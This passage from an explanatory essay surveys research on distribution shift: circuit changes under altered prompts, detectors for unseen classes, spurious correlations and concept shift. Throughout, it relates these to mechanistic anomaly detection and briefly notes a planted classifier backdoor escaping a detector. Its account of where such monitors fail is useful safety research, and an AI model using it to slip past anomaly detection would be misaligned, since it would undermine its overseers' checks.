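In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the circuit for John and Mary using changed prompts. One variant inserts "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. Another adds a further sentence about Mary, so that her name occurs three times. An algorithm that discards repeated names should fail on both. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time on the first variant, but its preference was weaker. The logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to that of "John" fell from 3.5 on the original prompts to 2.1 on the first variant and 1.2 on the second.

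The researchers then searched for the circuit from scratch on each variant. They found all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit, plus 10 new edges for the first variant and 20 for the second, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits. Through the new edges, the heads that already handled the repeated "John" also receive the information that "Mary" is repeated, which partly suppresses the right answer. This explains why the model got worse without a new mechanism. The result is close to what Xu had in mind, since the same components do the same jobs on a longer input.

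When tested in isolation, the original circuit had looked more robust than the full model. On the second variant, its preference for "Mary" was 3.2, more than twice that of the full model. This happened because such a test replaces the values on every path outside the circuit with averages. The path that signals the repeated "Mary" had not mattered for the original prompts, so it was outside the circuit and the test cut it. The isolated circuit could then suppress only "John".

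A large overlap doesn't guarantee the same mechanism either. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used the larger GPT-2 Medium to compare the name task with a colour task. The colour prompt lists three objects with their colours, for example a blue pencil, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads most important to the two tasks, 25 (78%) serve both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. But the repetition determines which word the copying heads ignore in the name task and where they look in the colour task. Adjusting four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. The seven heads that differ therefore include the ones that determine how the model uses the repetition.

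### Different circuits, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a covariate shift in which only the words' frequency in the training data varied, from rare to very common. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". This rule is the same for all words. The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On each model, they ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency bands and three times for a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

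There was some evidence that the circuits were specialised by word frequency. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. But in the largest model the difference in overlap was small, with 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Two searches within one band already produced circuits that differed in most of their edges, and changing the band added little to that difference.

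The circuits differed little in function. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four bigger models, the edges that most conditions shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also transplanted the internal state at the last word from one sequence into another. In at least 94% of cases, the four bigger models then gave the answer that belonged to the transplanted state, and whether the two sequences came from the same band made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that a network often has many interchangeable routes and that ACDC has to pick some of them, so small differences in the inputs can change which ones it picks.

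One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That is plausible, because in a second task, on subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. To check that the tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and found that the circuits differed in both function and structure. The study examined only connections between components, so rare words may still use different features inside the same components.

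### When circuits fail to transfer

Less uniform changes to a prompt can matter more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, subject matter or complexity but not the task itself. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

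The clearest decline was on a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one box. To a person, this is obviously the same task whether the question is about the first object or the eighth. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour.

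The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred to the other are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues note, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. Structural overlap hardly helps to decide which, because its median was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

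They also found that a single circuit can merge two mechanisms and still score well. They mixed addition problems with the box task and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the joint circuit had combined two different mechanisms, which its high scores did not reveal. The model may likewise use several normal mechanisms on a trusted set of varied inputs, and an explanation that covers all of them can hide a switch from one to another.

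### Addition in a real model

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined something close to Xu's example. Sun gave Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, addition problems in which each number had between one and eight digits. This makes 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun estimated the importance of every edge e in the model as

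c(e) = average of [error without e − error with e]

and ranked the edges by importance. The similarity of two combinations is the rank correlation between their lists, which is 1 if the edges are in the same order.

Whether Gemma counts as using one algorithm depends on the correlation required to link two combinations. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations form one family. At 0.6, they form about five, including one where both numbers have the same length, one where the first is longer and one where the second is longer. As the threshold approaches 1, each combination becomes its own family.

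Gemma's accuracy suggests that the families are meaningful, because it changed fairly smoothly within a family but fell steeply between some neighbouring combinations, such as from two six-digit numbers to a six-digit and a seven-digit number. Swapping the two numbers, which never changes the sum, changed accuracy by more than 20% in some cases. Sun found a similar effect in another model, phi-1.5, with logical expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value. Adding brackets to these expressions doesn't change the correct answer, but it lowered accuracy by 40% and changed which edges were important.

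This does not establish that Gemma has five algorithms. Different circuits can implement the same procedure, as Sun acknowledges and as Bayat Makou and colleagues later found for copying. Accuracy can also fall because a single procedure makes more mistakes on harder problems. Gemma had probably seen eight-digit numbers in training, so varying the length of the numbers did not necessarily take it beyond its training data. Even so, Xu's example is less straightforward than it sounds, because a model may not have one algorithm for addition that it could carry over to larger numbers.

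### Photographs, cartoons and sketches

For image classifiers, a typical covariate-shifted input is a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extracted a circuit for each class in each style and compared the circuits as graphs. Their score is

average similarity within a class − average similarity between classes

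where each comparison is between two styles. If the dog circuits for photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, as do those of every other class, and circuits of different classes have a similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes with the style, or if the circuits of different classes become alike.

The researchers trained 48 classifiers on PACS, a collection of seven kinds of object in four styles, and measured accuracy on a style left out of training. Classifiers that kept their circuits across styles also tended to stay accurate. The rank correlation between the circuit score and accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for CKA, a standard measure that compares activations instead of circuits.

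Banerjee and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have preserved its circuits. This seems too strong as a general claim. A network with one reliable circuit for photographs and another for sketches would classify both correctly without using the same circuit. The correlation is also across whole classifiers, so it cannot show whether a classifier used its usual computation on a particular sketch.

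Restricting a network to its circuit can be as misleading for images as it was for GPT-2. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that don't depend on the exact choice of example images. They repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets, each leaving out about 60% of the images, and kept only the components that the search selected consistently. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the full network was right on 7% of the images and the circuits on 94%.

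The test used each class's circuit only on images of that class, so this result is weak evidence that the network could recognise the objects all along and the rest of it got in the way. Removing everything outside the crocodile circuit also removes much of the evidence for other answers, and a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. Anani and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they searched for the circuits again on the new images. The stable circuits mostly overlapped more with their rediscovered versions than ordinary circuits did with theirs. This suggests that part of the computation survives the shift. The formal guarantee of stability is much narrower and, with the settings used for images, covers only adding, removing or replacing a single example.

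### The best layer to repair

An older approach was to retrain different parts of a network after a shift and compare the results. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on one dataset, then retrained only one block of layers on a small number of labelled examples from another. This often worked better than retraining the whole network, and the best block to retrain depended on the shift.

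| What changed | Example | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | blurred or noisy photographs | first block |
| Subtypes within a class | different kinds of vegetable | middle block |
| Link between features and labels | hair colour no longer goes with gender | last layer |

Real shifts showed a similar pattern. On tissue images from a new hospital with different lighting, accuracy was 86.2% without retraining, 92.3% after retraining the whole network and 95.6% after retraining only its first layer. On satellite images from other regions and years, retraining the last three layers worked best, reaching 44.9%, compared with 38.9% after retraining the whole network.

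Lee and colleagues suggest that a shift usually changes one step in the process that generates the data, and that only the corresponding part of the network needs retraining. One of their own datasets shows that the best part to retrain need not be where the network's computation changed. They kept the images the same and reversed the numbering of the ten classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. This pure concept shift left the computation at every layer unchanged, yet retraining the last layer worked best.

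A tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ shows the same thing for covariate shift. If a new scanner doubles every input, halving either weight repairs the output. Which repair works better in a real network also depends on how many examples it takes to learn. Lee and colleagues note that freezing layers helps because labelled examples are scarce, and on the corrupted photographs the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as they added more examples. The experiments are good evidence about how to adapt a network with few labelled examples, but only indirect evidence about its mechanism.

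### Intact and wrong

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with why the label is correct. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks that learned to recognise pneumonia partly from the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Its main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

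Suppose a classifier uses only the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If waterbirds start to appear on land, it calls them landbirds. These answers are wrong, but the classifier computes them exactly as before, so a mechanistic anomaly detector has no change in mechanism to detect. This is a covariate shift with respect to the whole image but a concept shift with respect to the background, because land no longer indicates a landbird.

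Suppose a classifier has two routes. One adds 2 points for water and subtracts 2 for land, and the other adds 1 point for a waterbird and subtracts 1 for a landbird. A positive total means "waterbird".

| Image | Background only | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2, right | +2 + 1 = +3, right |
| Waterbird on land | −2, wrong | −2 + 1 = −1, wrong |
| Waterbird on plain grey | 0, no answer | +1, right |

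When an image shows a waterbird on water, either the bird or the water would be enough for the model to answer correctly. On a grey background, the model still answers correctly but relies on the bird alone, which it never had to do in training. It is debatable whether this counts as a new mechanism. The bird also contributed to the output on ordinary images, so no part of the computation is new, but the usual explanation, "because there is water", no longer applies.

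Real networks trained on Waterbirds resemble the classifier with two routes. Kirichenko and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a network handled worst. It was 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. Another network, trained only on birds against matching backgrounds, reached 38.4% on the original images but 94% on grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their predictions. Pretraining on a large collection of other photographs probably helped, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

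They also came close to building the classifier that uses only the background. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress. In training, each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. When this pairing was broken, the network relied on the digit and got 0% right on the worst combination. Yet a simple classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. So finding information in a model's internal state does not show that the model uses it to produce its output.

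Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed to retrain only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. This matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst groups, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

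Even where the method works, it changes only the weights that the last layer gives to the activations before it, not the activations themselves. A detector that uses the earlier layers' activations would therefore give the same output whether the network relies mostly on the water or mostly on the bird.

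## What happens inside a model when it meets a class it has never seen?

The collapsed lung, an example of semantic shift, had no effect on the toy model's internal state. Real networks usually do respond to a new class, and they could do so in at least three ways.

Most image classifiers end with the same step. The last hidden layer contains features, which are numbers that rise or fall with patterns in the image. The network combines them into a score for each class k, called a logit:

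logit of k = b(k) + Σ w(k, j) z(j)

Here z(j) is the activation of feature j, w(k, j) is its weight for class k, and b(k) is a constant called the bias. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose a network distinguishes dogs from vehicles, and 60% of its training images showed dogs. The difference between its two logits is

dog score = 0.4 + 3 × fur + 3 × ears − 6 × wheels + 5 × stripes

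and the network answers "dog" if the score is positive. No training image contained stripes, so that feature was always 0.

| Image | Active features | Dog score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | fur 1, ears 1 | 6.4 | over 99% |
| Cat | fur 0.9, ears 0.8 | 5.5 | over 99% |
| Fried egg | none | 0.4 | 60% |
| Striped cushion | stripes 1 | 5.4 | over 99% |

The cat activates the features the network normally uses to recognize dogs, so the network misclassifies it without any change in mechanism. The cushion activates a feature that was inactive throughout training, and this feature alone produces the answer, so the mechanism has changed. The output doesn't reveal this difference, because the network classifies both as dogs with about equal confidence.

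The fried egg is a borderline case. It activates nothing, so only the bias remains, and the output is the share of dogs in the training data. The bias contributes to every output, so no part of the computation is new, but on ordinary images it never determined the answer. ARC's definition of an anomaly concerns the gap between an output and its average on the trusted set. The probability of "dog" is about 60% both for the egg and on average across the trusted set, so there is no gap, and falling back to a default is not an anomaly by this definition.

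Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cushion's case in such a pure form. If a feature is exactly 0 on every training image, its outgoing weights receive no gradient from those images, so they are unlikely to grow large. Large outgoing weights on such a feature more plausibly come from an attacker or from earlier training on other data. However, features that were each active in training can still occur in a new combination.

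### Missing familiar features

A simple way to detect a new class is to check whether the largest logit is unusually low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that this works mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested it on all ten. Images of known classes activated about 10 features above a fixed threshold on average, while images of new classes activated about 6.

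A second experiment tested whether the missing features belonged to the background. It used a classifier trained on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, with seven others held out, including cats and buses. Blurring the known objects but not their surroundings showed which features depended on the object. For the new object with the lowest top logit, the features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for 6.2 points of the drop. The other types of feature tracked accounted for 1.3.

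The same features explained nearly all the variation in the score across 857 images of new objects. Some new objects activated the familiar features less strongly than known objects did on average, but others activated them more strongly.

This breakdown could have missed the cushion's case because it sorts features by how they respond when known objects are blurred, which leaves out any feature that is inactive on all known objects. The average count of active features, which includes every feature, went down, but there may be exceptions.

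Two further tests by Dietterich and Guyer support the hypothesis. Both use the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. In the first test, the largest logit separated new objects from known ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Blurring the known objects lowered this to 0.54, so the detector barely separated them from new ones. The second test used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the whole pattern of activations lies from the nearest known class, including deviations in features irrelevant to that class. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the largest logit.

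A detector that recognizes new classes by a low top logit should fail when a new object appears next to a familiar one. If someone on a hoverboard passes a parked bicycle, the bicycle activates all its usual features and keeps the top logit high, so the detector misses the hoverboard.

Later work has kept the basic observation but complicated it. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that unfamiliar images have a lower top logit but higher logits for the other classes. It models their features as a mixture of two known classes, which might be dog and truck, plus noise. *BootOOD* (2025) still treats the overall size of the activations as a useful signal. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that the particular pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20% of the variance in detection performance, so a result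 for one network may not hold for another.

### Falling back to a default

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs moved away from the training data, neural networks' outputs tended towards one constant answer, close to the best answer possible without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the class frequencies in the training data, like the 60% for the fried egg. Researchers used to expect networks to behave erratically on distant inputs and to be confidently wrong.

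They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, sketches and product reviews. To measure how far a dataset was from the training data, they trained a small separate model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a variance, and on distant inputs the predicted variance grew, as the best constant answer requires. This suggests that the outputs don't simply shrink towards zero.

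This happens because a trained network's weights amplify some directions of its activations more than others. Suppose a layer's activations are (3, 0) for a typical training image, and the next layer uses only the first number. An image unlike the training data might produce (0.5, 2.9). This activation is almost as large, but the next layer receives 0.5 instead of 3. If this happens in layer after layer, the signal from the image fades and the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues observed this in networks for digits and small photographs. As they rotated the images or added noise, a smaller share of the activations lay in the directions that the weights amplify most, and the signal in the later layers weakened. When they calculated the network's output with no signal from a late layer, it was close to the best constant answer.

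In the third possible response, the activation (0.5, 2.9) is unlike anything in training, so a detector of unfamiliar activations would flag it, even though the unfamiliar part has no effect on the output. New activity is a new mechanism only if later layers use it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that training compresses a network's activity into a few main directions, which makes it unable to detect some simple geometric structures, and proposes treating the main and remaining directions separately. Examining the remaining directions may well reveal more unfamiliar inputs, but finding out whether activity there affects the output would take a further test.

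Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, so their evidence about semantic shift is indirect. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold. The pattern fits the weaker activations that Dietterich and Guyer measured on new classes. Neither study traced circuits, so both provide better evidence about the strength of the signal than about its path through the model.

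Whether a model's default answer is cautious depends on the answers it can give and how they were rewarded in training. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action on CIFAR-10, with +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing any of the ten classes without looking at the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the default is to abstain. The network did abstain more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, so it names a class even when almost no signal from the image reaches its last layer.

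### Appearance or novelty?

Detectors that read these features and logits may respond to a new class, or only to the unusual look of its images. Most test sets mix the two, since the photographs of new classes come from a different collection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to separate them. Their known classes were the 1,000 in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took new classes from the larger collection it belongs to, so that the style would stay similar. Then they removed ambiguous cases by hand, such as the viola, which looks almost the same as a violin, a known class. This left 31,807 images from 637 new classes, on which they tested nine detectors across 13 networks.

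One study tested nine detectors of new classes on photographs of new classes and sketches of known ones. A detector should give the photographs the higher anomaly score, but all nine did so less than half of the time. The AUROC was 0.46 for the simplest detector, which uses only the probability of the predicted class, and 0.26 for the worst. When ordinary photographs of known classes replaced the sketches, the simplest detector reached 0.80, and the best of the newer ones improved on it by less than 0.01.

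Sketches might just be further from the training data than the new classes. To check this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to match images by distance from the nearest training image. At the same distance, three newer detectors still responded more strongly to known classes in an artistic style than to new classes.

They also enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier remained 98% confident in the correct answer. Before the enlargement, three newer detectors ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images from new classes. Afterwards, two of them ranked it as more familiar than only about 61%. This is a single image, but it shows that a detector's score can change a lot while the prediction stays the same.

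Even when applied to networks with random weights, the detectors scored blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while their detection of new classes was near chance. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should score as more familiar than any other. The detectors are therefore probably responding in part to a property of the images that is preserved through any network, trained or not.

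Several measurements might separate appearance from novelty if a single score mixes them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces one such method, DISC. It adds different amounts of noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which is trained for that task. It compares the results using several measures of pixels, texture and structure, and a small classifier uses these measurements to predict what kind of unfamiliar image it is.

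With ImageNet as the familiar data, DISC identified the kind correctly 62% of the time. Individual detectors based on a classifier reached at most 23%, and combining them all gave 34%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DISC and the combined detectors both reached about 71%, so much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from using several scores instead of one.

DISC treats each dataset or type of corruption as its own kind of shift, which isn't quite the same as classifying shifts as covariate or semantic. A method can recognise handwritten digits by their black backgrounds, for example, without detecting that their class is new. More importantly for the question of mechanism, DISC takes its measurements from the diffusion model, not the classifier, so planting a backdoor in the classifier would not change them.

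### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing a different detector would not solve the problem. Feature-based methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, and logit-based methods test whether the model is uncertain which known class to choose. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on the known classes does not require it to learn how inputs from other distributions differ.

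A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified those three with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had never required the network to learn to tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that a class is new. A network is rightly unsure how to label some ordinary ImageNet photographs because they show several objects, and logit-based detectors separated such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about close-ups of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as about ordinary photographs. Confidence alone can't establish whether the textures activate familiar features, as the cat did, or take an unusual route through the network, as the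 cushion did.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier on a network's features, using labelled examples of both known and new classes, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. "Irreducible" seems too strong, because a nonlinear detector, or one that also uses earlier layers, might do better. The stronger finding is that most existing detectors did much worse than this linear classifier. Much of that gap arose because only some features distinguish a given new class, and those features vary from class to class.

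*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely accepts the argument and reports a similar gap on other data, but adds that some of the bad results have a more mundane cause. In one widely used benchmark, the supposedly unknown images included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class from the unknown images raised the detector's AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

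If a network that has never seen a dog labels one "cat" because of the features it always uses for cats, an out-of-distribution detector should flag the input because its class is new. A mechanistic anomaly detector should not flag it, because the network produced the label in its usual way. Checking whether the model's internal response is atypical is therefore the wrong test for unfamiliar data, but it is much closer to the right test for an unusual mechanism.

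In language tasks, it can be unclear whether an unfamiliar input should count as a new class, because that depends on the task. For a model that sorts news stories into sport and politics, a match report in verse has a new style but is still sport, while a story about an earthquake has a new topic and belongs to neither class. For a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the earthquake is also a new topic, but the possible answers stay the same.

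Li and colleagues tested a model of this second kind, which was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. They set the detectors to accept 95% of those pairs, then gave the model pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. SNLI has the same three possible answers but uses sentences based on photo captions. QNLI is a different task that pairs questions with sentences that may contain the answer. Detectors based on uncertainty accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs, about as many as random selection would accept.

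Li and colleagues count both results as failures, which is fair for the question pairs because the usual answers don't properly fit them. But if the model judges the captions correctly, it is hard to see why a detector should reject them.

### Relative to a particular model

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that an input should be rejected if the deployed model misclassifies it and accepted if the model classifies it correctly, whatever distribution it came from. A sketch of a dog should therefore be accepted for a classifier that recognises it and rejected for one that doesn't. Inputs from new classes should always be rejected, because the model has no correct label for them.

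Like an unseen class, a mechanistic anomaly is defined relative to a model, but an input can meet one definition and not the other. The table applies both definitions to the network for dogs and vehicles and to the birds from the previous section.

| Input and answer | Reject under Averly and Chao's rule? | New mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog with visible fur and ears, "dog" | no | no |
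| Waterbird on land, "landbird" because of the background | yes | no |
| Cat, "dog" | yes | no |
| Dog hidden under a striped blanket, "dog" | no | yes |

In the last case, the network gets it right only because of the stripes, and would give the same answer for a cushion.

Averly and Chao's rule also depends on how the classes are defined. Yang and colleagues discuss showing a cat to a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. The classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and so give the cat the same label as the dogs. This is wrong if the label means "dog", since the cat then belongs to a new class, but right if it means "animal", since the cat is then a covariate-shifted input. The computation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which description is correct by inspecting the model's internals.

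### Why near classes can be harder

New classes that resemble known ones are usually harder to detect. With ImageNet as the known data, the largest logit reached an AUROC of 0.82 on a set of new classes chosen to be easy and 0.73 on one chosen to be hard, according to Dietterich and Guyer. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for models' tendency to mistake very similar new classes for known ones with high confidence.

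An unseen class can be harder to detect when it resembles a known one. An input unlike the training classes, such as a photograph of a street number shown to an object classifier, is more likely to leave familiar features inactive or to produce activity in unusual directions. An input from a similar class shares many features with a known class, so the model can process it as usual and misclassify it. A detector may then find neither a weak signal nor unusual activity.

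How near a new class is to the training classes depends on the features a network has learned, and people can judge this only roughly. Striped textures look nothing like most objects in ImageNet, but the networks were just as confident about them. The risk may be greater for models trained for a narrow task. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that supervised training reduces the effective number of feature dimensions especially severely when all the training images come from a single domain. A pneumonia classifier trained only on chest X-rays may therefore have few features left to distinguish a collapsed lung from a healthy one.

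Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its examples resemble the new classes that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It sorted bottles and cans into the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with skyscrapers.

Training on a wider range of classes seems to help more. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes and another on the same 10 plus 80 others, then tested how well each could separate the original 10 from 10 classes that neither had seen. The extra training raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the detector still used only the logits of the original 10. The additional classes made the network learn more specific features, so it represented fewer of the new objects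 like familiar ones.

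## Can a change in the correct answer be seen from inside the model?

In a pure concept shift, the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, so nothing changes inside a model with fixed weights. But many real concept shifts may not be pure, because whatever changed the correct answers may also have affected the inputs.

### Hidden context

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes tasks in which the correct answer depends on a context the learner doesn't observe. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines hidden context as information that matters for the label but is missing from the input. It could be a new lending policy, a new medical guideline or a change in who does the labelling.

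For example, suppose doctors diagnose pneumonia in 80% of patients with a faint shadow under an old guideline, but in 20% under a new one. The new guideline applied to 10% of the training images and applies to 90% of the images the model now receives. Faint shadows are as common as they were in training. The table shows what happens to images with a faint shadow, depending on what else the input records.

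| The input also records | Change in the inputs | Chance of a pneumonia diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 74% → 26% |
| the guideline | new guideline: 10% → 90% | old guideline: 80%, new guideline: 20%, both unchanged |
| the font of the image's caption | new font: 15% → 55% | new font: 56% → 21%, old font: 77% → 32% |

The event is a pure concept shift in the first row, where a classifier that answers "pneumonia" to every faint shadow drops from 74% to 26% accuracy. In the second row it is a covariate shift, and a classifier that has learned to use the guideline is 80% accurate in both periods.

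In the third row, the new guideline came with new software, which not every department installed. The software's new font appears on 60% of images under the new guideline and 10% under the old one. P(X) changes because the font becomes more common, and P(Y|X) changes because the font is only a clue to which guideline was used. Someone monitoring the images could notice the new font, but couldn't tell from the images alone that the diagnoses had changed too, because a software update without a new guideline could look exactly the same. The model may also discard the font, in which case the change can't be seen in its later layers.

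Recording the context isn't always enough for the model to determine the correct answer. If no department had used the new guideline during training, the second row would contain a value the model had never seen. A detector could flag that value, but only new diagnoses or the text of the guideline could show how to label a faint shadow.

Whether a shift looks pure can also depend on when people compare the data. Suppose honest and fraudulent purchases form two clusters that slowly circle each other between January and December until they have swapped places. The two months then have the same P(X) but opposite labels. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that someone who watches the intermediate stages may be able to follow such a change without labels.

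### How common such shifts are

The best evidence comes from tabular data about people, journeys and accidents. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. It then used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* to divide the drop in accuracy among three causes: hard but familiar cases became more common, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and the new data included cases that were rare or absent in training.

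In 169 pairs of populations, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. A change in P(Y|X) was the main cause in 80% of these pairs by one count in the paper, and accounted for over half of the loss in 87% by another. One example is a model that predicts whether a taxi ride will take at least 30 minutes, trained in New York City and tested in Bogotá. A later version of the study, with eight datasets and 172 pairs, also found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift.

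These percentages don't apply to all dataset shifts. The 169 pairs include only shifts that did serious damage, which excludes covariate shifts that a model handles well. Tables also contain little information about each case. The income-prediction table has only nine variables, so a lot of context could be hidden. A photograph or a long document may contain more traces of its context.

In Wang and colleagues' study of the income data, a model trained in California to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. The relation between inputs and income differed most for graduates in business and education, whose jobs tend to require a lot of communication. The researchers suspected that language was the reason, and adding each person's English proficiency from the census reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The apparent concept shift was therefore largely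 a covariate shift in a variable missing from the inputs. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extended this work to 7,650 shifts between US states and territories. Its method uses a language model to convert each table row into a list of numbers, and can add a description of the place to stand in for missing variables. According to the paper, the main difficulty is that the training data may contain little information about how the relation will change.

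### Monitoring without fresh labels

Correct answers often arrive too late to help. According to Solozobov, they take 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. In money laundering investigations, they can take years. Until the correct answers arrive, a pure concept shift goes undetected, even by a mechanistic anomaly detector, because the model still computes its outputs as it did on the trusted set.

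Impure shifts can trigger an alarm, but most alarms may be unrelated to any change in the correct answers. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for a change in the input distribution gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Logging the context is an easy precaution. A hospital that stores the guideline version with each image knows when the rule changed, even if the classifier never receives that information. Without such a record, someone has to collect new labels, and it helps to know which groups to collect them from. Wang and colleagues added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Cases from the groups where the relation had changed most improved the models more than cases drawn from the whole population.

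### The vault as a concept shift

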